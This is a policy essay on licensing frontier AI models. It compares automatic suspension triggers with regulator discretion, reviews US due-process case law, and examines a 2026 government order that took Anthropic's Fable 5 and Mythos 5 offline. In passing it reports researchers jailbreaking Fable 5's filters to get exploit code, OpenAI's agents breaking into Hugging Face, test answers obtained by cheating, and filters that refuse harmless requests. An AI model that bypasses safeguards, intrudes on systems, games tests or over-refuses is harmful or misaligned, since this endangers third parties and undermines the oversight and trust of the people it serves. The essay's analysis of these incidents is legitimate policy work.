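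A bank regulator also has an easier way to close a company. The FDIC usually sells a failed bank to a healthy one over a weekend, and customers can reach their insured deposits on Monday. FDIC officials told GAO that the 90-day limit helped because buyers had time to examine the bank and offered more for it. Nobody would buy a dangerous model to keep running it, but a licensing law could require developers to keep an older, safer model ready for customers or to arrange for a competitor to serve them. In the earlier example of time inconsistency, a regulator wouldn't suspend a careless developer because suspension cost society 10 and the expected harm was 8. If a backup model cut the cost of suspension to 7, the regulator would suspend, and the developer would have a reason to take care.

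GAO's method for finding better triggers would work poorly for AI. GAO had nearly 300 recent bank failures to compare with thousands of surviving banks, so it could estimate how much each warning sign increased the chance of failure. An AI regulator will have only a few developers to study and, hopefully, no catastrophes. It could learn from near misses, but it wouldn't know how many of them would have become disasters.

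The Gujarat study found that discretion helped mainly by letting the regulator choose which factories to inspect. That benefit would shrink too, because a regulator overseeing five developers instead of 960 factories can keep staff at all of them. Choosing what to examine would still matter inside each company, where AI agents may produce more records than anyone can read. An experienced inspector might know which tests deserve attention, and under a fixed schedule a company might behave well only when it expected an inspection.

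The California result depends on differences in compliance costs, which may be smaller among a few rich companies than among hundreds of towns. If so, tailoring penalties to each developer would gain less. Models and their uses vary much more than developers' compliance costs, so discretion would be most useful for deciding which model to stop and which customers could keep access. It would be least useful for deciding whether a developer that could afford a safeguard should have installed it.

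## Speed of response and what the courts require

A regulator that is willing to suspend a license can still be too slow. Responding to a dangerous model involves four stages:

- detecting the problem
- establishing the facts, such as what the model did and whether it could do it again
- deciding whether to suspend the license
- carrying out the suspension

An automatic trigger removes only the decision stage. People still have to notice the incident or run the test, and then switch the model off. Establishing the facts may even take longer, because a developer that loses its license at a score of 80% has a strong reason to argue that the true score was 78% if it can't ask an official for leniency.

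Suppose that detecting a problem takes 5 days, establishing the facts takes 10, deciding takes 20 and carrying out the suspension takes 1. Suspending a license then takes 36 days under regulator discretion and 16 under an automatic trigger, which skips the 20-day decision. But if the developer disputes the test result for 30 days and the model keeps running in the meantime, the trigger takes 46 days. If the license lapses before the dispute, the trigger still takes 16. The trigger's speed therefore depends heavily on when the developer gets a hearing, and US law limits how long the government can delay that hearing.

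A regulator with discretion can also act first and hold the hearing later. It can suspend a license on a strong suspicion, and may not need to finish establishing the facts first. A trigger takes effect only once someone has confirmed that the developer met the trigger's condition.

### Three suspensions and their dates

Cases from two other industries give an idea of how long each stage takes.

| Case | Event | Order | Legal test |
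|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise's driverless cars | Crash on October 2, 2023 | October 24, 2023, 22 days later | Unreasonable risk to the public, or a need for immediate suspension to keep people on the road safe |
| StarFlite Aviation | Allegedly false records, November 2019 to November 2024 | February 27, 2026, about 15 months after the last of them | Safety and the public interest require revocation, and an emergency requires it immediately |
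| Boeing 737 MAX | Crashes on October 29, 2018 and March 10, 2019 | March 13, 2019, 135 days after the first crash and 3 after the second | An emergency related to safety in air commerce requires immediate action |

All three tests are standards, with no numerical threshold.

In the Cruise case, another car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and she fell into the path of a driverless Cruise car. According to the suspension order from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (California DMV, 2023), the Cruise car braked hard and stopped. It then tried to pull over, moving about 20 feet at up to 7 mph with the pedestrian still underneath. The next day, Cruise showed the department a video that ended at the first stop. The department learned about the second movement from another government agency, received the full video on October 13 and suspended the permits on October 24.

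Cruise said at the time that it had played the whole video at the meeting. A law firm hired by Cruise later reported that employees had tried to, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept regulators from seeing all of it. The firm also reported that nobody from Cruise had pointed out the second movement.

The regulators took 11 days to get the full video and another 11 to issue the order. An automatic trigger could have saved at most the second 11 days. On October 3 the regulators had seen only footage of a car braking for a person another driver had hit, and few lawmakers would want a permit to lapse because of that.

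The department's regulations require it to "immediately suspend or revoke" a permit when safety on public roads requires it. But the department still has to judge when that is, so the suspension wasn't immediate. The department also treated Cruise's failure to disclose the second movement as an unreasonable risk in itself, because it delayed the safety review. If an AI licensing law similarly made hiding an incident a separate ground for suspension, developers would have less to gain from delaying the fact-finding.

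Cruise had 60 days to request a hearing, but a request would not have paused the suspension. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) says there is "no set time for a suspension", and Cruise had to show that it had corrected the deficiencies before it could resume.

### Emergency revocation in aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can revoke an airline's certificate if it investigates and decides that safety and the public interest require revocation. The U.S. Code's *Amendments, modifications, suspensions, and revocations of certificates* (2020) normally requires the FAA to tell the company its reasons and hear its answer first. If the company appeals to the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, the order is on hold until the appeal ends. In an emergency, the FAA can skip the prior hearing and make the order effective immediately.

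The company then has a fast route to challenge the order, which NTSB's *How to file Emergency Appeals* explains along with the statute:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The company asks the NTSB to review whether there is an emergency | 2 days after receiving the order |
| The NTSB rules on that request | 5 days after the request |
| The company appeals the revocation itself | 10 days after the FAA serves the order |
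| A judge completes the hearing | Within 30 days |
| The NTSB makes its final decision | 60 days after the appeal |

In the five-day review, the judge considers whether putting the order on hold would be likely to compromise aviation safety, and both sides can submit evidence about the emergency, according to the regulation reproduced on CustomsMobile. Congress added this review in 2000. Before that, according to AVweb's *The “Hoover Dam”*, a company had no such way to challenge the FAA's claim of an emergency.

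These deadlines control what happens after an order, but there is no deadline for issuing one. In February 2026 the FAA (2026) revoked the certificate of StarFlite Aviation, a Texas charter company, with immediate effect. It alleged that managers had faked the training records of at least 10 pilots over five years, and that unqualified pilots had flown at least 170 flights as a result. The announcement doesn't give the date the FAA found out, so the delay could have come from detecting the problem, proving it or deciding what to do. An automatic trigger for falsified records would have helped only if the FAA was slow to decide.

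The FAA has also acted too hastily. On May 24, 2008, it grounded Air Trek, a Florida air ambulance company that had operated for 30 years without a violation. It then revoked the company's certificate, alleging 14 violations. By the fourth day of the hearing it had withdrawn nine of them, according to AviationPros' *NTSB Finds FAA's Revocation of Air Ambulance Operating Certificate "Short on Proof"* (2009). The judge found that the FAA hadn't investigated the withdrawn allegations thoroughly and ordered it to pay legal fees, as AIN's *FAA Loses Air Trek Appeal* (2010) reported.

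Even so, Air Trek stayed grounded, because the judge replaced the revocation with an indefinite suspension, to last until the company satisfied the FAA that it could operate safely. The judge ruled in October 2008, the NTSB upheld the decision in April 2009, and Air Trek got its certificate back about a year after the judge's ruling. A company can waive the fast deadlines to get more time to prepare, which may be why the appeal took much longer than 60 days. If an AI developer were suspended for that long, its model would probably be obsolete before it could offer it again, so a deadline for deciding on restoration matters as much as a deadline for the hearing.

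### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. FAA engineers didn't fully understand the plane's flight-control software until after the crash, and the agency began asking Boeing detailed questions about it only in January 2019, according to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform*.

But the FAA's November 2018 risk analysis had already projected about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the software. ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* reported that the FAA and Boeing agreed it would be enough to remind pilots of existing procedures and then update the software. In March 2019, before the update was ready, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed and killed 157 people.

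The FAA received preliminary flight data the next day but had trouble comparing it with the data from the first crash. Other early information suggested the software might not be to blame, according to a review by the Transportation Department's inspector general, quoted by AVweb. 2LT's *Some US FAA staff said Boeing 737 MAX should be grounded* reported that the same review found that some FAA staff wanted to ground the plane sooner, but senior officials chose not to.

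The FAA publicly maintained that it had no data showing the planes were unsafe. It grounded them on March 13, hours after Canada joined some 40 other countries in doing so (Miller and Gillies, *Boeing 737 Max 8s grounded in US, Canada after crashes*, Associated Press, 2019). Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019) called the order a retreat from the agency's earlier strategy of reaffirming that the plane was safe.

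The legal test doesn't explain the FAA's delay in grounding the planes. The agency's order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), relied on new evidence from the wreckage and better satellite data. This evidence showed only "some similarities" between the crashes, enough to investigate whether they had a shared cause. If those similarities amounted to an emergency, the FAA could probably have declared one on March 10.

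A trigger that grounded any model after two fatal crashes within six months would have grounded the 737 MAX on March 10, three days before the FAA did. A trigger tied to the FAA's November risk analysis could have grounded it before the second crash. This makes the 737 MAX the strongest of these cases for removing the deciding stage. But the FAA staff who produced that analysis would have been under much more pressure to lower their risk estimate if a high one had automatically grounded Boeing's best-selling plane.

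The inspector general later recommended that the FAA document how it makes decisions such as grounding a fleet, and the FAA agreed, HSToday reported. The grounding lasted 20 months and cost Boeing more than $20 billion.

Airlines carried out the order quickly. It let planes in the air continue to their next planned landing, and airlines could get permits to fly empty planes to storage. An order against an AI model could similarly let the developer finish a task that would be dangerous to interrupt. If customers use the model over the internet, as they did with the ones Anthropic withdrew in June 2026, there are no copies to recall. Detecting the problem is harder. OpenAI did not connect the Hugging Face break-in to its agents until a week after it ended, so even an instant trigger or a decisive regulator would have been too late to stop it.

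### Notice and a chance to comply

The general federal law on suspending or revoking licenses is section 558(c) of title 5 of the US Code, part of the *Administrative Procedure Act*. Before starting proceedings, an agency must give the license holder written notice of the facts and an opportunity to "demonstrate or achieve compliance", except in cases of willful violation or where public health, interest or safety requires otherwise.

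Giving a developer the chance to achieve compliance after a notice would weaken an automatic trigger. The developer would have much less reason to be careful if it could wait for the notice, fix the problem and keep its license.

Suspending a dangerous model would normally fit the safety exception in section 558(c) of the Administrative Procedure Act. But an agency usually decides whether the exception applies, and an automatic trigger leaves no time for that decision. Congress could solve this by exempting the trigger from section 558(c) in the licensing statute. The exemption would have to be express, because under the Act, later laws can't override it by implication.

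Section 558(c) also causes a problem for the metered license that Aguirre proposed, under which a model stops unless the regulator renews its permission. If the holder of a license for a continuing activity applies for renewal in time, the old license doesn't expire until the agency has decided. So if the regulator did nothing, the model would keep running. Congress would have to override this part of the section too.

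### When the Constitution requires a hearing

The Constitution forbids the government to take property without due process of law, and Congress can't override that rule. A license usually counts as property if the law allows the government to withdraw it only on particular grounds. The main question is then whether the holder must get a hearing before losing the license or can get one afterwards.

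Courts answer it with a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which weighs three factors:

1. How much the decision affects the private person or company.
2. How likely a mistake is under the current procedure, and how much another safeguard would help.
3. What interest the government has in acting, including the cost of the extra procedure.

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that George Eldridge's disability benefits could be stopped without a prior hearing. It considered such a hearing less useful in disability cases than in welfare cases, partly because disability decisions normally depended on "routine, unbiased medical reports", in the words of a Social Security Administration summary. The lower court had required a prior hearing because, by the Supreme Court's account, these decisions can involve subjective judgments about conflicting evidence.

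A year later, the Court applied the test to a fixed trigger. Illinois law allowed the state to revoke the license of a driver whose convictions indicated carelessness or disrespect for traffic laws. State officials had issued a regulation that turned this vague standard into a rule requiring revocation after a third suspension within ten years. A truck driver named Love reached that point in 1975 after three speeding convictions and lost his license without a prior hearing.

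In *Dixon v. Love* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Illinois's revocation of Love's driver's license without a prior hearing. The Court saw little risk of error because the decisions were "largely automatic" and Love had been able to contest each traffic conviction in court. He didn't dispute the convictions, so a hearing would only have let him ask for leniency. The Court added that if requesting a hearing delayed every revocation, drivers would do so routinely. It also praised the rule for giving drivers clearer notice and treating similar drivers equally.

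*Dixon* helps supporters of automatic triggers because the more precisely a law defines the ground for suspension, the less a prior hearing can add. A hearing about whether a model poses an "unreasonable risk" could last for weeks, but there might be nothing to discuss at a hearing about whether a developer has had three confirmed incidents.

But a precise ground isn't enough if it omits a fact that the law's purpose makes relevant. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Court struck down a Georgia law that suspended the license of any uninsured driver involved in an accident who didn't post security for the damages. The law was meant to make drivers pay for accidents they caused, yet the state refused to consider whether the driver was at fault. *Dixon* distinguished the Georgia law because its purpose was to secure payment, while the Illinois law was meant to keep dangerous drivers off the road.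 An AI trigger that counted incidents regardless of fault would be safer from challenge if the statute stated clearly that its purpose was to stop dangerous models, not to punish careless developers.

### Disputed test results

Love's convictions were final before the state counted them, but an AI test result would usually be new and open to dispute. The developer could argue that the testers had chosen the wrong version of the model, turned off safeguards that customers couldn't turn off, or accepted answers the model got by cheating. OpenAI could have made several of these arguments about the ExploitGym test it ran in July 2026.

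Disputing a suspension doesn't automatically entitle the developer to a hearing beforehand. In *Mackey v. Montrym* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld, 5 to 4, a Massachusetts law that suspended a driver's license for 90 days for refusing a breath test after a drunk-driving arrest. Donald Montrym refused the test and apparently changed his mind about 20 minutes later, but the police declined to test him. Even after a judge dismissed the drunk-driving charge, the state had to suspend his license. The Court accepted suspension without a prior hearing because a police officer could easily observe a refusal, and a driver could get an immediate hearing by walking into a state office.

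*Barry v. Barchi*, decided the same day, is closer to a disputed AI test. A laboratory found a drug in the urine of a New York racehorse after a race in June 1976. Under the state's rules, officials presumed that the trainer, John Barchi, had either drugged the horse or failed to guard it, unless he could show otherwise. He denied both, and two lie-detector tests supported him, but the state suspended his license for 15 days.

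The U.S. Supreme Court held that the state could suspend Barchi before a hearing, because an expert's test result gave it probable cause even before anyone had a chance to challenge the result. But the law set no deadline for a hearing afterwards, and it gave officials another 30 days after the hearing to decide. Barchi could have served the whole suspension before anyone examined his case, and the Court ruled this unconstitutional.

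The racing rules in *Barchi* worked as a presumptive trigger, so the case suggests that a similar design for AI could survive a court challenge if a prompt hearing followed. How soon the hearing must be held and decided depends on the length of the suspension. The FRONTIER Act allows the hearing decision to come as late as day 40, which would be hard to defend for a suspension of only 30 days.

Barchi also had some chance to respond before his suspension. He learned of the test result 16 days before it began and gave investigators his side. An AI law could give developers two days to object in writing, which would catch obvious errors, such as a test of the wrong model, without much delay.

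The stakes are far higher for a frontier developer than for a driver or a horse trainer, so the risk of a mistake would carry more weight. Suppose that:

- suspending a safe model for the month before a hearing costs $300 million
- leaving a dangerous model running for that month has an expected cost of $100 million

If the trigger is wrong 5% of the time, suspending first has an expected cost of $15 million, and waiting for the hearing has an expected cost of $95 million. If it is wrong 40% of the time, suspending first costs $120 million and waiting costs $60 million. Judges don't do this calculation, but the *Mathews* factors lead to the same kind of comparison. An unreliable trigger makes a prior hearing more valuable, unless the possible harm is very large. If leaving the dangerous model running had an expected cost of $1 billion, suspending first would be better even if the trigger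 were wrong 40% of the time.

Lawmakers could make an incident count work more like the Illinois system by settling disputes as they arise. A neutral official would quickly decide whether each incident counted, and the developer could appeal while it still had its license. Most disputes would then be settled by the third incident. Federal aviation law already works partly like this, since the FAA must revoke a pilot's certificate after certain drug convictions if it finds that the pilot used an aircraft in the crime.

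This wouldn't work for a capability threshold, where a single test can decide the matter. The best substitute is probably a government laboratory that follows a published method and repeats the test before reporting a result. Repeating the test would delay the suspension by a few days but leave the developer less to dispute.

### Are the due process concerns negligible?

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examined whether American courts would allow a system of government approval for AI models. They call the due process concerns "negligible" in their summary and expect slow agency rulemaking to be a bigger obstacle. They want Congress to exempt AI approval from the usual requirement to publish a proposed rule and take comments. That would let an agency update a trigger much faster, but outsiders would have less chance to notice a weak one.

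"Negligible" seems about right for a developer that has never had a license. Mark and Scher rely on *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), in which the Supreme Court held that a professor on a one-year contract had no right to a hearing when his university didn't renew it. That right requires a legitimate claim to the thing at stake, not just a hope of getting it. A developer applying for its first license would be in a similar position, although Mark and Scher warn that heavy spending before approval might lead it to claim more.

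The word fits much less well once a developer has a license. In discussing *Bell v. Burson*, they themselves conclude that a court may require a hearing before the government terminates a license, except when a model poses an imminent danger. They expect courts to accept that exception for AI because courts have accepted it for diseased food, and uncontrollable AI would be far more dangerous. But a judge would also want evidence that the particular model was dangerous. An inspector can see and smell that meat is rotten, but experts may disagree about whether a model is dangerous even after weeks of testing.

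Due process therefore probably wouldn't stop Congress from creating either kind of suspension power, but a statute that left out a prompt hearing could fail in court, as New York's did in *Barchi*. If a judge put the suspension on hold during the lawsuit, the model could keep running for months, even though the drafters had meant suspensions to take effect within days.

Mark and Scher suggest that licenses should lapse unless renewed, so that developers don't acquire a permanent claim to them. That would help the government refuse a renewal, but it wouldn't make a suspension faster. A developer could still demand due process if the government suspended its license mid-term, and under section 558(c) a timely renewal application would keep the old license in force until the agency ruled on it.

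## Predictability for developers and the June 2026 order against Anthropic

A developer that wins its hearing has still lost weeks of sales, so it would rather know in advance what could make it lose the license. Suppose a model costs $400 million to train and will bring in $600 million if the developer is allowed to sell it. Training is worth the money only if the chance that the government blocks the model is below one in three. If nobody can estimate that chance, investors will want a higher return or stay away. A company that builds its product on one model faces similar uncertainty when deciding whether to pay for a backup.

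Baker and Raskolnikov (2017), in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, aren't surprised that well-advised corporations will accept less favorable rules as long as the rules are clear. They concluded that uncertainty about the law or the facts harms firms when regulators target the larger departures from what the law requires. A firm gains nothing if it turns out to have done far more than necessary, but it can be penalized if it did slightly too little.

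### How an unclear standard changes behavior

A vague standard can make a firm either too careful or not careful enough. A firm that takes too little care may escape a penalty, which reduces its incentive to take care. But each extra bit of care also lowers the chance of a penalty, which increases that incentive, especially for a firm with a lot to lose. Craswell and Calfee's *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986) is the classic treatment, and their 1985 working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, sets out the mathematics.

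Suppose a license is worth 20 to a developer, and the regulator will suspend it if the developer spends too little on safeguards. The right amount is 10. In the first row of the table, the developer knows that the regulator requires 10. In the other rows, it thinks three requirements are equally likely. The middle columns show the developer's spending plus its expected loss from suspension.

| Possible requirements | Cost of meeting the lowest | Cost of meeting the middle one | Cost of meeting the highest | What the developer spends |
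|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | | 10 | | 10 |
| 8, 10 or 12 | 21.3 | 16.7 | 12 | 12 |
| 2, 10 or 18 | 15.3 | 16.7 | 18 | 2 |

The average requirement is 10 in every row. A little uncertainty makes the developer spend too much, while a lot makes it gamble on a lenient regulator. But if the license were worth 40, the developer in the last row would spend 18. Frontier licenses would be very valuable, so too much caution is probably the more likely mistake. Excessive caution also harms the public, for example when a model refuses harmless requests.

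Suspension encourages this caution because a developer that narrowly misses the standard loses as much as one that ignored it. Calfee and Craswell found that if the penalty starts near zero and grows with the extra harm, firms never take too much care, although they may still take too little. A narrow order for a small shortfall, such as a ban on one use of a model, would work somewhat like such a penalty.

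A precise trigger leaves developers with the same uncertainty if the test is unreliable. The working paper points out that random errors in measuring a firm's conduct affect its incentives in the same way as doubt about the standard. A developer may know that the limit is 80% but not whether its model will score 76% or 84%.

All of this assumes that a company can make suspension less likely by being careful. If the decision depended instead on the company's standing with the White House, extra safeguards would not protect it, and hiring lobbyists would be a better use of its money.

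### Going right up to a known line

The developer in the first row spends exactly 10, which is ideal if 10 is the right amount. If 12 were needed to address the danger, the developer would still stop at 10, much as many French firms stopped at 49 employees. Under a slightly vague standard, it would have spent 12.

That is a weak argument for keeping companies guessing. A regulator can't easily control how uncertain they are, and with wider uncertainty the same developer spends only 2. Lawmakers who suspect that 10 is too low can require 12.

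### The order of June 12

The best test so far of discretionary withdrawal came in June 2026, when a US government order effectively took two of Anthropic's models off the market. Anthropic had no frontier license, but the order worked much like an emergency suspension.

On June 2, President Trump signed the executive order that set up voluntary testing and disclaimed mandatory licensing. A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for general use and had filters to block dangerous hacking requests. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to a Reuters story carried by the Miami Herald,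 *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Amazon researchers then got around the filters. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official told Axios the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

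At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model without a license from his department, even if that person lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

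Lutnick relied on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department control exports of emerging technologies, and he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". An expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power. Export control experts questioned whether the law applied, because customers reach AI models over the internet and the export rules don't cover remote access.

The reason for the order was unclear even to Anthropic. According to Reuters, Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. But he didn't explain why that risk made the restrictions necessary, according to Bloomberg's account of the letter, carried by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic understood from officials that the real concern was the method of bypassing Fable's filters.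 Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) mentions another concern, that Mythos had gone to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

Better filters would address the first concern, and stricter vetting of customers would address the second. A company that doesn't know which concern the government has can't be sure how to fix the problem.

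### Anthropic's reply and the effect on customers

Anthropic complied the same day but disputed the order. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that officials had described the evidence only verbally. The company understood that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It said no tester had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic thought that narrower jailbreaks were possible against every company's safeguards, and that a rule against them would therefore "essentially halt all new model deployments". It still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models through a transparent, fair statutory process based on technical facts.

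Anthropic later tested whether other models could reproduce the findings in Amazon's report. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it listed, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. This is strong evidence that the technique added little to what attackers already had, although it comes from Anthropic, whose product was at stake. It also doesn't rule out that someone would have found a more dangerous technique.

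The shutdown affected a model that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It also hurt people using the models for defense. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now needed to check their users' nationality.

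Allied governments also lost access. Anthropic had offered Mythos to the European Union in early June after weeks of negotiations, and the EU lost access days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country dependent on others for technology can be "unplugged overnight". A week before the order, the administration had directed that no company should be able to cut off an AI system that American forces depend on. In Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026), Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, said the order undercut the government's own program to promote exports of American AI.

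Investors had reason to worry too, since Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. Chatham House called the government's unpredictability bad for investors but didn't estimate the cost.

### The talks and the restoration

Anthropic's staff met with officials almost every day after the order. Talks in Washington on June 15 ended without an agreement, according to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*. On June 26, Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again, including their foreign employees, and did the same for Anthropic's foreign employees. His letter left out Fable 5, although that version had more safeguards.

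Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on July 1, 19 days after the shutdown. His letter tied the decision to three commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic would look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Almost any change could meet the second condition, so the risk of another sudden order remained.

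Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter stops harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, and Anthropic considered the blocked behavior routine defensive work. That looks like the excessive caution in Craswell and Calfee's model, although the government may have thought the extra margin of safety worthwhile.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

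While Anthropic was negotiating, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to hold back the full release of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. Its source said officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

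OpenAI agreed. On June 26 it opened GPT-5.6 to around 20 organizations that the government had approved, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) noted that the administration was to approve customers case by case and that its criteria were unclear. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said the model had not crossed the "critical" threshold for hacking in the company's own safety framework, and objected to making this kind of government process the long-term default.

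After more testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, OpenAI launched the model publicly on July 9. A source told Axios that the administration had approved the launch. A White House official denied this in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models. If so, OpenAI was not legally obliged to delay a wider launch by about two weeks, although the order against Anthropic had shown what might happen to a company that refused.

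The limits applied to OpenAI's customers but not to its own experiments, which were the more immediate danger. Officials had spent weeks deciding who could use GPT-5.6 Sol. Two days after its public launch, OpenAI's agents, some of them running on that model, began the break-in at Hugging Face.

### The unpublished framework

The June executive order gave the government until August 1 to finish its voluntary testing framework. The White House said it had met the deadline but wouldn't reveal what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

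The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework's text under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued for it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In September the government handed over 132 pages of records, which revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four categories, including the framework's text, the legal authority for it and the documents naming the government's "trusted partners".

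On October 30 the government replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found for that narrower request. They include a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government withheld the records despite an agreement it had reached with Protect Democracy in September.

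Some secrecy is reasonable, but a government can publish its criteria, deadlines and appeal procedure without publishing its tests. The companies that take part may know more than the public does, but a new developer, an investor or a foreign customer can't find out what a model has to do to stay on the market.

### What is known about the motive

Reporters have seen Lutnick's letters, and Anthropic has confirmed the main dates and the Amazon report. Unnamed sources say officials approved Fable 5 and later asked Anthropic to pause it. The claim that the government was punishing Anthropic is an inference, mostly from an older dispute.

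That dispute began when Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk, which no American company had been labeled before. Anthropic challenged the designation in court. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by 2 to 1. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

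These rulings concerned the designations, not the export controls, which a different department issued. The California ruling makes retaliation in June more plausible but does not prove it. Anthropic's tests also make it more plausible, because they showed that other models could do the same things, and the government issued no order against those models.

However, the government also restricted OpenAI's model, and it lifted the order against Anthropic in less than three weeks. The warning came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic with little to gain from harming it. OpenAI received a request rather than an order, but an earlier refusal by Anthropic, if there was one, may explain the difference. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), which is very critical of the administration, accepts that the action may have been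 legitimate, but argues that the secrecy and the administration's record of retaliation leave little reason to give the administration the benefit of the doubt.

Commerce could have reduced the suspicion by explaining its order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) suggested public guidance on the threat, how to fix it and whether other models had similar weaknesses. When a regulator gives no reasons, outsiders can't tell whether it acted on a real threat or on dislike of the company.

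### Whether discretion was at fault

Critics of discretion can point out that Anthropic had no way to comply in advance. If the Reuters report is right, it submitted its model for testing, got approval and lost the model three days after launch. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for releasing such a model. Companies also couldn't be sure which officials they had to satisfy. Commerce signed the order, the Treasury secretary received Amazon's warning, and two White House offices made the request to OpenAI. Axios reported that the Treasury secretary and the national cyber director clashed over who should lead the response.

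Supporters of discretion can point out that the government acted within three days of the release, on a problem that no drafter had listed as a trigger. California took 22 days to suspend Cruise's permits after its crash. If the technique had unlocked the full abilities of Mythos, acting within three days might have prevented serious attacks, and waiting for a complete investigation would have looked reckless. The Commerce Department's spokesman also cited the speed of the two-week effort that led to the partial release. But the order was fast partly because officials didn't have to give Anthropic a hearing or test their evidence against other models first, and a few hours of testing on GPT-5.5 might have changed their minds.

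A third view is that the trouble came from the lack of a suitable law. Transformer says government oversight of truly dangerous models is probably necessary but calls this version arbitrary. Lutnick had to use an export statute, so he banned foreigners even though the apparent concern was what anyone could do with the model. Just Security similarly says Commerce may have no option except private, one-off orders unless the government is willing to consider broader safety rules.

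This third view fits the facts best. A statute could have let Lutnick act the same evening while requiring him to give reasons, state what Anthropic had to fix and hold a prompt hearing. Such a statute would have made the procedure predictable, but not necessarily the result, because a developer would still have had to guess how weak its filters could be before an official called the risk unacceptable.

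### The same facts under a published trigger

If a trigger had been published, Anthropic would have known before June 9 whether it met the trigger's conditions, but the result would have depended almost entirely on what the trigger measured.

| Condition for suspension | Probable result for Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| Hacking ability above a set level, tested without filters | Blocked before release, together with Mythos 5 |
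| Hacking ability above a set level, tested with filters | Stays available |
| Any successful way around the filters | Suspended, and probably every competing model too |
| A universal jailbreak | Stays available |

The first condition would have been harsher than the actual order, because even trusted defenders would have lost access to Mythos 5 unless the law exempted them. The third is the standard that Anthropic said would halt the industry. The other two would not have stopped the model on the evidence in Amazon's report.

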